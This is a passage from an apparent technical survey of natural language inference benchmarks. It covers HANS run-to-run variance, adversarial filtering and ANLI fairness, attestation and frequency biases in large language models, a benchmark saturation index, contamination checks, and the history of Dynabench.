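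The runs have almost identical MNLI scores, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI pairs. Yet one run got no subject-object swaps right and another got two thirds right. The 0% for swaps in the original HANS paper matches the worst of these runs, so BERT usually does better than that figure suggests.

Differences between single runs can easily be mistaken for differences between training methods. With a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the gap between two runs of the same model on the non-entailment overlap pairs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). If a new method raises the average by 5 points, a researcher would need about 46 runs with each method for that gain to be twice its standard error, since 12 × √(2/46) ≈ 2.5.

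Overall HANS accuracy looks more stable than this, because it averages over six groups of pairs and only one of them varies so much. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several kinds of model ten times each and looked only at overall scores. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 1.51 points on HANS, 0.24 on MNLI and 3.76 on the numerical stress test by Naik and colleagues.

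To find the cause, they split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. If Cᵢ is 1 when the model gets pair i right and 0 when it gets it wrong, then for N pairs

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum covers all i < j

The first part comes from each pair's own variation between runs, and the second comes from pairs that tend to be right or wrong together. For HANS, the square roots of the two parts are 0.10 and 1.51 points, so nearly all of the variation comes from the second. This is expected with templates, since a run that learns to handle one sentence from a template will probably handle most of the others too.

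The total variance is about 230 times (1.51 / 0.10, squared) what it would be if the pairs varied independently, so the 30,000 HANS pairs are about as informative as 130 unrelated pairs for comparing training methods. Adding templates or training runs would make the comparison more informative, but generating more sentences from the same templates would hardly help.

Choosing the best version of a model from each run doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose when to stop training and tested on the other 20%. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. They recommend that researchers report several runs and both parts of the variance, and that future test sets use more varied sentences.

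McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end at many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues, who studied the same 100 models. Models that did well on the overlap pairs and models that did badly lay in separate basins, which are regions of good solutions with worse ones in between. An average over all the runs may describe neither group well, so the range is also worth reporting.

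### Models that the examples were chosen to defeat

An unusually low score may result more from how the test was made than from the model, as with the RoBERTa adversaries' below-chance scores on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI. It is fairer to ask whether the examples are also harder for other models, and whether scores on them rank those models correctly.

Answering it properly would require many versions of ANLI, each written against a different adversary, which would be very expensive. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, therefore mostly studied a cheaper method called AFLite, which removes easy examples from an existing dataset. They adapted it to filter the validation sets of MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice datasets. For MNLI, the procedure was as follows:

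1. Fine-tune an adversary model on 10% of the training pairs, then use it to turn each pair into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict labels from these lists, each on a different random selection of 50,000 training pairs.
3. For each pair, calculate the share of classifiers that predict its label correctly. For a training pair, count only the classifiers that did not train on it.
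4. Remove every validation pair for which this share is at least 75%. Also remove the most predictable training pairs that meet this threshold, up to a maximum of 10,000.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining pairs, and stop when fewer than 10,000 training pairs meet the threshold.

The validation pairs never help to train the classifiers. In most cases, the first pass alone removed more than half of them.

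Phang and colleagues repeated this with 18 adversaries, from a small model trained on a million words to large versions of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They then fine-tuned all 18 models separately on the full training set and tested each on every filtered set. Stronger adversaries generally left harder examples. Most models got 80–90% of the full MNLI validation set right, but none scored above 45% on the examples left by the strongest adversary.

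The filtered sets were much less useful for comparing models, because the ranking changed from one adversary to another. Nearly every model fell several places on the set it had helped to filter, and none rose, but the ranking changed even without those results. Some of this instability is probably noise. With the strongest adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few answers could change their order.

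Another problem is that filtering favours pairs whose labels people dispute. Five people had labelled each validation pair. The table shows how often their labels matched the majority label on the MNLI pairs that remained after filtering.

| Adversary | Its accuracy on the full MNLI validation set (%) | Labels that match the majority, remaining pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.5 |
| Smallest model | 60.2 | 87.2 |
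| BERT-base | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.6 | 75.4 |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 90.8 | 73.2 |

A pair needed at least three matching labels out of five to get into the dataset, so this figure cannot fall below 60%, which makes a drop from 88.5% to 73.2% larger than it looks. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but they argue that accuracy against a single label is a poor way to score them.

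They also tested their models on ANLI after training them only on SNLI and MNLI. In round 1, about half of the models did no better than chance. In rounds 2 and 3, most were at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large was markedly below chance in both rounds. The examples were therefore hard for models in general, but especially hard for RoBERTa.

Phang and colleagues are cautious about this result. Their 18 models included only two of ANLI's adversaries, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and neither was among the strongest models in the filtering experiments, where the rankings were most distorted. Results from AFLite may also not carry over to ANLI, because people wrote new examples for ANLI and checked the labels. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure a test's difficulty.

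### What a failure can mean

A failure on ANLI is harder to interpret than one on HANS, which targets particular shortcuts. The worker who wrote an ANLI example offered only a guess about why the model might have been wrong.

A model could also fail on ANLI because it doesn't know a fact that an example depends on. The WANLI paper objects to ANLI for this reason, citing the 58% of examples tagged as needing outside knowledge or additional facts.

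One reply is that nobody can understand ordinary text without such knowledge. In a round 3 example that Nie and colleagues published, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The correct label is entailment, but the model answered "neutral". The expert tagged the example as needing facts, but the main fact needed is that people who chant a name think they know it. A reader who didn't realise this would miss part of what the passage means.

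MNLI requires outside knowledge too. All 100 BERT models in *BERTs of a feather* misclassified a pair in which someone breaks an object "to about the length of his forearm" and the hypothesis says it was only a couple of inches long. A reader has to know roughly how long a forearm is to see the contradiction. The models also all misclassified a pair in which a character nods in one sentence and shakes his head in the other. It is hard to say whether knowing the difference is knowledge of the world or of the word "nod".

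The opposing view is strongest when the premise is supposed to be the only source of information. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, argue that NLI answers should not depend on prior knowledge. They imagine a system that answers questions from a legal document or a company's rulebook. If it adds things it learned elsewhere, it may misrepresent the document.

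The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between two uses of knowledge. Knowing the length of a forearm helps a reader connect the premise to the hypothesis, which seems to be a normal part of reading. It is a shortcut, however, for a model to ignore the premise because the hypothesis is true in the real world. ANLI's tags don't separate these uses, so the 58% figure doesn't show whether the dataset tests the right thing. To diagnose a single error, an evaluator could add the missing fact to the premise and test the model again. If the model then answers correctly, it probably lacked the fact or failed to recall it. If not, the problem is more likely to be the inference.

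### What a pass can mean

A model that passes HANS has avoided the heuristics in those sentences, but it may rely on other shortcuts elsewhere. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists features besides high word overlap that can push language models towards "entailment", including a hypothesis more than five words shorter than its premise and a speculative word such as "might".

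Large language models are trained on so much text that they may already have learned whether a hypothesis is true. This also gives them a shortcut that was much less available to the models of 2018. McKenna and colleagues use the term "attestation bias" for the tendency to answer "entailment" when a statement is familiar. They tested for it with Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentence pairs in which both sentences mention the same two things, such as "Google bought YouTube" and "Google owns YouTube".

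They first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one from another pair. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. The hypothesis was as familiar as before, but "entailment" was now almost always wrong. (In a manual check, about 10% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident.)

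GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when it classified the hypothesis as true (41.3%) as when it did not (18.8%). The ratio was 1.9 for Meta's LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for Google's PaLM-540B. Those two models had only been pre-trained, so the bias must come from pre-training. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates to 39.0% and 17.6% but left the ratio at 2.2.

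To see how much this affects scores, McKenna and colleagues split the original pairs by whether the model's memory pointed to the correct label. Relying on memory gives the right answer for "Google bought YouTube" followed by "Google owns YouTube", but the wrong one if the sentences are swapped, since owning a company doesn't entail having bought it. In the table, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last two columns show results after the researchers replaced names with labels such as "location X".

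| Model | Memory agrees with the label | Memory disagrees | Agrees, names hidden | Disagrees, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 scored close to chance when their memory conflicted with the label. For all three models, hiding the names narrowed the gap between these examples and those where memory matched the label, which suggests that the models use names to recall facts. In a smaller test, GPT-4 scored 14.8 points above a baseline of always answering "entailment" when the other models' memories mostly matched the label, but only 5.6 points above it when they didn't.

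An ordinary hypothesis-only baseline may not reveal attestation bias, because the bias comes from pre-training and not from cues in the dataset. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the bias by having a language model rewrite the premise as several statements that it rates as true, then combining its answers to the resulting questions.

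Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, found the same bias in newer models. They measured how many percentage points more often a model wrongly answers "entailment" when it considers the hypothesis true than when it doesn't. They tried to reduce the bias in two ways, by having the model reason step by step and by training it on 11,000 examples with random names. Many of these examples were false but logically valid, such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London".

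| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Both remedies helped, and training helped more, but the same kind of training seems to make models rely more on a different shortcut. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared how common the verbs are in each premise and hypothesis. In MNLI and three other datasets, the hypothesis has more common verbs than the premise, on average, when the premise entails it, and rarer verbs otherwise. This partly reflects language itself, since general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "whisper" entails "talk", which is the more common word. A model can therefore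 often be right by predicting entailment when the hypothesis has the more common verbs.

To test this, the researchers divided Levy/Holt into pairs that follow the pattern and pairs that go against it. They measured performance as the area under a curve, with higher values being better:

| Model | Follows the pattern | Goes against it | Follows, after training | Goes against, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
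| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Cheng, Wang and Steedman conclude that training teaches models the frequency pattern and makes them worse at inferences that go against it. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points on pairs that follow the pattern, but their scores on the other pairs rose or fell by less than 3 points. Training made little difference to Llama-3-70B's scores on either group. All the models in these studies are older or much smaller than the best models of late 2026, which may be less affected.

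HANS leaves little room for either shortcut. Its sentences are about unnamed judges and actors, so there are no facts to remember, and its hypotheses reuse the verbs of their premises. ANLI is more exposed because many of its premises are Wikipedia passages about real people and things. An evaluator could ask a model whether each ANLI hypothesis is true, false or unknown without showing it the premise. The evaluator could then show it the premises and compare its accuracy on examples where its first answer matched the label with its accuracy on the rest. Much higher accuracy on the matching examples would suggest that the model relies on memory, though those examples might also be easier for other reasons. Changing the premises so that the correct labels change, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for SNLI, would be a more direct test.

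## Recognising when a test set has stopped distinguishing models

A valid, correctly labelled test set can still be no help in choosing between models if the best ones all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and the best score is near the highest the test allows. If only the first condition holds, they call the test stagnated.

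Stagnation can end when models improve. In their slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Scores on it stayed close together until a breakthrough in how models were built.

The definition doesn't use human accuracy because models can remain distinguishable after they pass it, and because researchers often don't have it or measure it inconsistently. On HANS, for example, crowdworkers scored 76% and linguists 97%.

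### Calculating a saturation index

For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best published scores and compared the gap between the first (s₁) and the fifth (s₅) with the error to be expected from a test of n examples:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁) / √n + s₅(1 − s₅) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if all five models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high and 0.9 or more as very high, and a test set in either range is considered saturated.

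Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n in their formula for the standard error, where the usual formula divides by n, and this makes the error much larger. They made the change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen examples to several hundred thousand, and the largest would hardly ever count as saturated under the usual formula. The table shows five of their benchmarks. Its last column gives the same gap in ordinary standard errors, which is R multiplied by the fourth root of n.

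| Benchmark | Content | Examples | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks, updated regularly | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

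LiveCodeBench counts as saturated on the index even though its first- and fifth-ranked models are almost three ordinary standard errors apart, a difference most researchers would accept as real. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one model beats another.

The index also measures only the first half of the definition. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, which automatically puts the best model at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but the index puts LiveBench in the same category as MATH-500, where the top models score 98–99%.

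The result also depends on how many models are included. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation of 0.92), but only 48% kept the same category.

### Which benchmarks wear out

The study covers 60 text benchmarks, most taken from the reports companies publish with their models. Twenty-nine (48%) were saturated, 14 of them at the very high level. The 60 include ANLI but not HANS or WANLI. The table shows the properties the researchers expected to matter.

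| Property | Benchmarks in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | – | 43% saturated if under two years old, 55% if over five |
| Size of test set | – | Larger tests have a lower index |
| Who made it | 24 experts, 18 crowdworkers, 13 people with automatic help, 5 fully synthetic | Expert-made tests are less saturated than others of similar age |
| Access to test data | 52 public, 8 private | No clear difference |
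| Answer format | 28 fixed choices, 31 free text | No clear difference |
| Templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Language | 44 English only, 16 multilingual | English tests are more saturated, but also older |

When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, age and size were the most consistent predictors. The evidence for age is modest because its trend alone was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the index, whose error term shrinks as n grows. If a test becomes 16 times larger and the models' scores stay the same, R doubles, and an index of 0.90 falls to 0.66. Larger tests do measure small differences better, but the correlation doesn't independently prove this.

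The findings about safeguards against saturation are also weaker than they look. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation, but they had only eight private benchmarks and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Their sample of 14 benchmarks with templates has the same limitation. They also suggest that adversarial or regularly updated tests may last longer, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which both add new questions over time, are among the saturated benchmarks.

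### How small a gap ANLI can detect

Anyone who wants to compare two models on ANLI needs the ordinary standard error. Round 3 has 1,200 test examples, so for a model that gets 70% of them right it is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,200) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

The standard error of the difference between two such models is 1.3 × √2 ≈ 1.9 points. A gap is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about twice that, or 3.7 points, so two models that are one point apart can't be ranked.

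This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of examples. Both models answer the same 1,200 examples, so a more sensitive test uses only those where exactly one model is right. Suppose there are 120 of these, and model A gets 66 right and model B gets the other 54. A is ahead by 12 examples, which is one percentage point. But a fair coin tossed 120 times would give a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time, so the models still can't be ranked.

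If two models still differed on 10% of examples, an evaluator would need about 3,800 examples to reliably rank them when their scores are one point apart, more than the 3,200 in the three ANLI test sets combined. Evaluators who publish each model's individual answers as well as its total score let others make this kind of comparison.

The saturation index requires a much larger gap between models than the ordinary calculation does. If the best model scored 70% on ANLI's round 3, the index would count the test as saturated whenever the fifth-best model was within about 6.7 points of it, a gap of 3.5 standard errors by the ordinary calculation. The index treats the 1,200 examples as only about 35 (√1,200), which seems too few for pairs that people wrote individually. The same rule reduces HANS's 30,000 examples to 173, which is close to the roughly 130 unrelated pairs that HANS is equivalent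 to when comparing training methods, so the discount may suit examples generated from templates better.

### ANLI scores since 2019

The scores in the table come from round 3, but they mix development and test sets and different ways of preparing the model, so only large differences mean much.

| Year | Model | Preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 44.4% |
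| 2022 | ALBERT-XXLarge | Fine-tuned on the same datasets | 57% |
| 2024 | Best of six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models | Solved examples in the prompt | Under 70% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned on SNLI and complex model-written pairs | 57.4% |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | Solved examples in the prompt | 66.8 (macro-F1) |

GPT-3, in 2020, was the first large language model whose developers tested it on ANLI. It scored poorly, and they concluded that NLI was difficult for such models. Madaan and colleagues, who describe this history, write that no developer has reported an NLI score with a new language model since. That is probably wrong, because Akhtar and colleagues included ANLI in their set of benchmarks, and they generally admitted a benchmark only if it had appeared in at least five developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025. They made some exceptions, mainly to include more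 multilingual, templated and free-text tests, but ANLI is none of these, so it most likely qualified through the reports. Some of those reports may have come out after Madaan and colleagues finished their paper in late 2024.

Madaan and colleagues wanted to know whether NLI tests had stopped being informative or developers had merely stopped using them. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models, using only pre-trained versions. The models answered each question by choosing between lettered options.

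Without solved examples in the prompt, all six models did badly on ANLI, HANS, MNLI and SNLI. Adding one solved example improved scores a lot, and they levelled off at around ten examples. The larger models then clearly beat the smaller ones on all four tests, so an evaluator who had tried only prompts without examples might have wrongly concluded that the tests couldn't separate the models. The best scores reached 80–90% on some tests, but no model exceeded 70% on ANLI's round 3.

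Before calling a test stagnated, it is worth checking that the models can follow its format. Models trained to follow instructions need less help with this. In *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), even those models with about 4 billion weights scored well above chance on round 3 of ANLI without any solved examples.

Perez and colleagues studied whether a prompt of limited length should contain many short examples or a few long ones. They sorted ANLI examples into four groups by length and built prompts of up to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from one group at a time. The table gives each model's macro-F1, an average over the three labels that penalises both assigning a label wrongly and missing it where it applies. On a balanced test, macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy.

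| Model | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.84 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.09 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.85 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.38 |

Round 3 easily separates the three larger models from the three smaller ones, but it doesn't rank the larger ones consistently. Without examples, Phi-4 is first and Gemma is last, and with examples they swap places. The scores in the right-hand column are probably also a little too high, because each is a model's best score from several prompts, and some of those prompts will have done well by luck. This could account for most of Phi-4's 2.35-point gain.

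The saturation index for these scores also depends heavily on which models are included. If Perez and colleagues used all 1,200 examples, the index is 0.93 (very high) for the best three results but 0.20 (low) for the best five, which include two of the small models.

None of these results gives a current upper limit for ANLI. The largest model that Perez and colleagues tested has 30 billion weights, and the models that stayed under 70% in 2024 are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Even in 2024, the largest T5 model that Hosseini and colleagues trained on ANLI scored 73.4% on the ANLI development set, though this figure also covers the two easier rounds. Only new tests of the best current models can show whether round 3 still distinguishes them.

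### HANS and MNLI in 2026

Small language models trained on MNLI still get much of HANS wrong. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a small part of MNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment |
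|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 93.3 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With guidance | 91.5 | 93.1 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 93.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With guidance | 92.9 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

The guidance is two short texts, one describing how to do the task properly and one describing a tempting mistake. During training, the model receives each example once on its own and once with each text. Training rewards the model for giving the correct label after the first text and, more weakly, penalises it for giving the correct label after the second. At test time, the model receives neither text.

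All four versions score nearly the same on MNLI but range from 39% to 50% on the non-entailment half of HANS, so HANS shows a difference that MNLI doesn't. It is unclear how much of this difference is real, because scores on this half can vary a lot between training runs and the paper doesn't report the spread. The gap between the two halves of HANS is too large for that variation to explain. Both models still answer "entailment" far too often when the words overlap.

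### Why scores come together

In each round of ANLI, Nie and colleagues kept only test examples that had fooled that round's model. Some of these examples were difficult mainly for that kind of model, as Phang and colleagues' results suggest for RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. This difficulty disappears as newer models replace the original ones, whether or not the newer models are better at inference. The remaining difficulty is the kind an ordinary reader would recognise, such as a calculation with dates.

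HANS and ANLI both come with training data, which can teach a model the patterns in the test. Min, McCoy and colleagues showed that a few hundred swapped sentences can be enough for one part of HANS. The largest T5 model scored 18 points higher on ANLI after training on ANLI than after training on MNLI. Some of this gain is probably real improvement in inference, and some is familiarity with how ANLI's writers worked. If only some models in a ranking have seen the test's training data, the ranking should therefore mark which ones.

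Better pre-training can also remove the weakness that a test targets, even if the model never sees anything like the test. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same 2 trillion tokens of text and code. With four solved examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model never got above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and overtook a fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion.

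Fine-tuning on MNLI may bring the weakness back. In Min, Yang and Wein's study, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without fine-tuning, while Gao and colleagues' Llama scored about 70% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is only suggestive because GPT-4o is a much stronger model, but it is a reason to report how a model learned the task alongside its HANS score.

A test set with too few templates can stop distinguishing models. HANS has only 30 subcases, and a model tends to get most examples in a subcase right or most of them wrong, so two models that handle the same constructions will have nearly the same score. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between using templates and saturation, but their 14 templated benchmarks cover many kinds of task, and few are likely to be as repetitive as HANS. Scores for each subcase can still distinguish models when the total score no longer does.

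Wrong or disputed labels can keep scores well below 100%, and RoBERTa may already be near that limit on WANLI. They can also change how models rank. Madaan and colleagues scored their six models on about 1,600 disputed MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, first against the original labels and then against the majority of 100 new labels per pair.

| Model | Original labels | New majority labels |
|---|---|---|
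| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 |

In one of the pairs, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. Llama 3.1 405B answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 people, but this counts as an error because MNLI's original label is neutral.

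With the new labels, Llama 3.1 70B moves past Mixtral 8x22B, and the gap between the best model and the third-best shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6. Some of the apparent difference between the top models came from labels that most people reject. These pairs are the most disputed in MNLI, so the effect on the full development set would be much smaller. But when all the leading models score above 90%, disputed pairs make up much of their remaining errors.

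Models may have seen the test examples during pre-training, a problem known as contamination. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. The HANS, ANLI and WANLI test sets have all been public for years.

Madaan and colleagues checked for contamination by searching the training data of their own two models for runs of eight tokens that also appear in a test example. The more of an example these runs cover, the more likely it is to have leaked. They then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the examples whose overlap fell below a threshold. If a model gets 72% of 1,000 examples right but only 70% of the 800 below the threshold, the estimated gain from contamination is 2 points.

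The researchers found almost no overlap for HANS. SNLI and MNLI had a lot, but the overlap didn't raise scores, probably because the matching text was in the premises, which come from public sources. Nearly every ANLI example had some overlap. At the lowest threshold the estimated gain jumped, but so few examples were left for comparison that the researchers attributed the jump to chance.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain high NLI scores. Their evidence supports this for the two models they trained, but one was at chance on three of the tests and had no high scores to explain. They could not search the training data of the six finished models in the same way, and later models may have been trained on more of the test material. The method also can't show whether a matching premise appeared together with its hypothesis and label, which a model would need to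 memorise the answer. Searching for the hypotheses alone would be more informative for ANLI, since its writers made them up and seldom copied them from public text.

### Saturated or merely abandoned

Developers can stop reporting a test for reasons other than saturation. It may have gone out of fashion, or it may not resemble what their customers do. An old best score on such a test shows only when people stopped testing models on it. For example, Madaan and colleagues found clear differences between models on ANLI, which they believed developers had given up four years earlier.

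MNLI is the closest to saturation. Gao and colleagues' models reached 92–95% accuracy on it after training on only a small part of the data. Many of the remaining answers marked wrong are on pairs whose labels people dispute, so a higher score would not clearly mean a better model.

HANS was not designed to rank the best models and is of little use for doing so. It can still show whether a fine-tuned model has learned the overlap heuristic, as it did for Gao and colleagues. A diagnostic test that every model passes has also served its purpose, as long as people keep running it on new models in case the weakness returns.

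It is harder to tell whether WANLI still distinguishes models, because its makers offered it mainly as training data and recent results for its test set are often part of an average, as in Stacey and colleagues' study. If two good models both score about 76% on it, the cause is more likely to be the random choice of label where the two workers disagreed than a shared weakness in inference. Scoring the models only on the pairs where the workers agreed would show which explanation is right.

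A test that no longer separates the best models may still be useful for smaller ones or during training. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose as their two models trained, on a scale where 1 means every checkpoint beat the one before and 0 means no trend. For the larger model, MNLI reached 0.77 and ANLI 0.67. For the smaller one, MNLI reached 0.34 and SNLI only 0.05, because a model's scores don't rise steadily while it is still guessing.

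## Replacing a worn-out test set

When Nie and colleagues released ANLI, they wrote that if models caught up with it, "we will always be able to collect a new round". Anyone can repeat the procedure, but they have to host the models, pay the writers and checkers, and get other researchers to use the result. Dynabench was an attempt to do this continuously.

### Dynabench

Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020 (Meta AI, *Introducing Dynabench*, 2020). *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a website that uses ANLI's procedure for any number of tasks and rounds. The site also shows writers which words contributed most to the model's answer.

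The site's first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. ANLI supplied the first three NLI rounds, and Kiela and colleagues started a fourth. They took its premises from a wider range of Wikipedia articles and had the writers try to fool two models with different designs, so that the examples would depend less on the weaknesses of one kind of model.

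By April 2021 the four NLI rounds had 170,294 examples. ANLI's three published rounds have 169,265 of these, so the fourth had added only about 1,000. Kiela and colleagues also report a verified error rate of 33.24% for NLI, which they take as a sign that the task is far from solved. This is hard to reconcile with ANLI's overall rate of 9.52%. Even if every new example had fooled a model, the combined rate would be only about 10%, so the 33% probably comes from a different set of examples.

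The platform grew quickly. In *Dynatask*, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) count 24 tasks, 38 rounds and 559,229 examples. Adding a task had taken months of programming, but with their new system it took only a short configuration file. Researchers who used the site still had to find and pay their own crowdworkers.

Thrush and colleagues call ANLI an ongoing project, but the fourth round seems to have had little influence. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes the platform's system for scoring models, lists SNLI, MNLI and the first three rounds of ANLI as the basis for the NLI ranking. HANS was one of several additional tests. The studies from 2024 to 2026 in the previous section also used round 3, from 2019, as the hardest ANLI test.

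Facebook later handed the project over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its computer hardware benchmarks, according to a notice in Facebook Research's *Dynabench* repository. MLCommons planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a competition about dataset quality. Its working group's page, *Data-centric ML*, lists finding a sustainable funding model among the group's goals. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, has since used Dynabench to give participants access to six chatbots for a leaderboard. Regular NLI rounds do not seem to be among the platform's new uses.

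### One round of adversarial questions

A new round usually provides training data as well as a test, so its value depends partly on what models learn from it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this experimentally in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Crowdworkers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned them to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write without a model. All three groups used the same passages and received the same basic pay, plus a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled a model.

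For the comparison with BERT, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random selection of questions from the same writers, whether or not they had fooled it, and the third came from the people who wrote without a model. The table shows the percentage of questions for which BERT then gave exactly the reference answer, averaged over ten training runs.

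| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older questions written to fool RoBERTa | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| HotpotQA | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| TriviaQA | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 |

Adversarial training data usually helped on other adversarial tests, but ordinary data was better elsewhere. For BERT, ordinary data was significantly better on nine of the 12 outside datasets. The differences were smaller for RoBERTa, which scored 60.0%, 65.4% and 66.4% on SQuAD after training on the same three sets.

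The questions that had fooled BERT were mostly worse training data than the random selection. This seems to conflict with ANLI, where verified model errors were much more useful than unverified examples. One possible reason is that Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions. Selecting apparent model errors also selects questions with wrong reference answers, so the set that fooled BERT probably contained more wrong answers than the other two sets.

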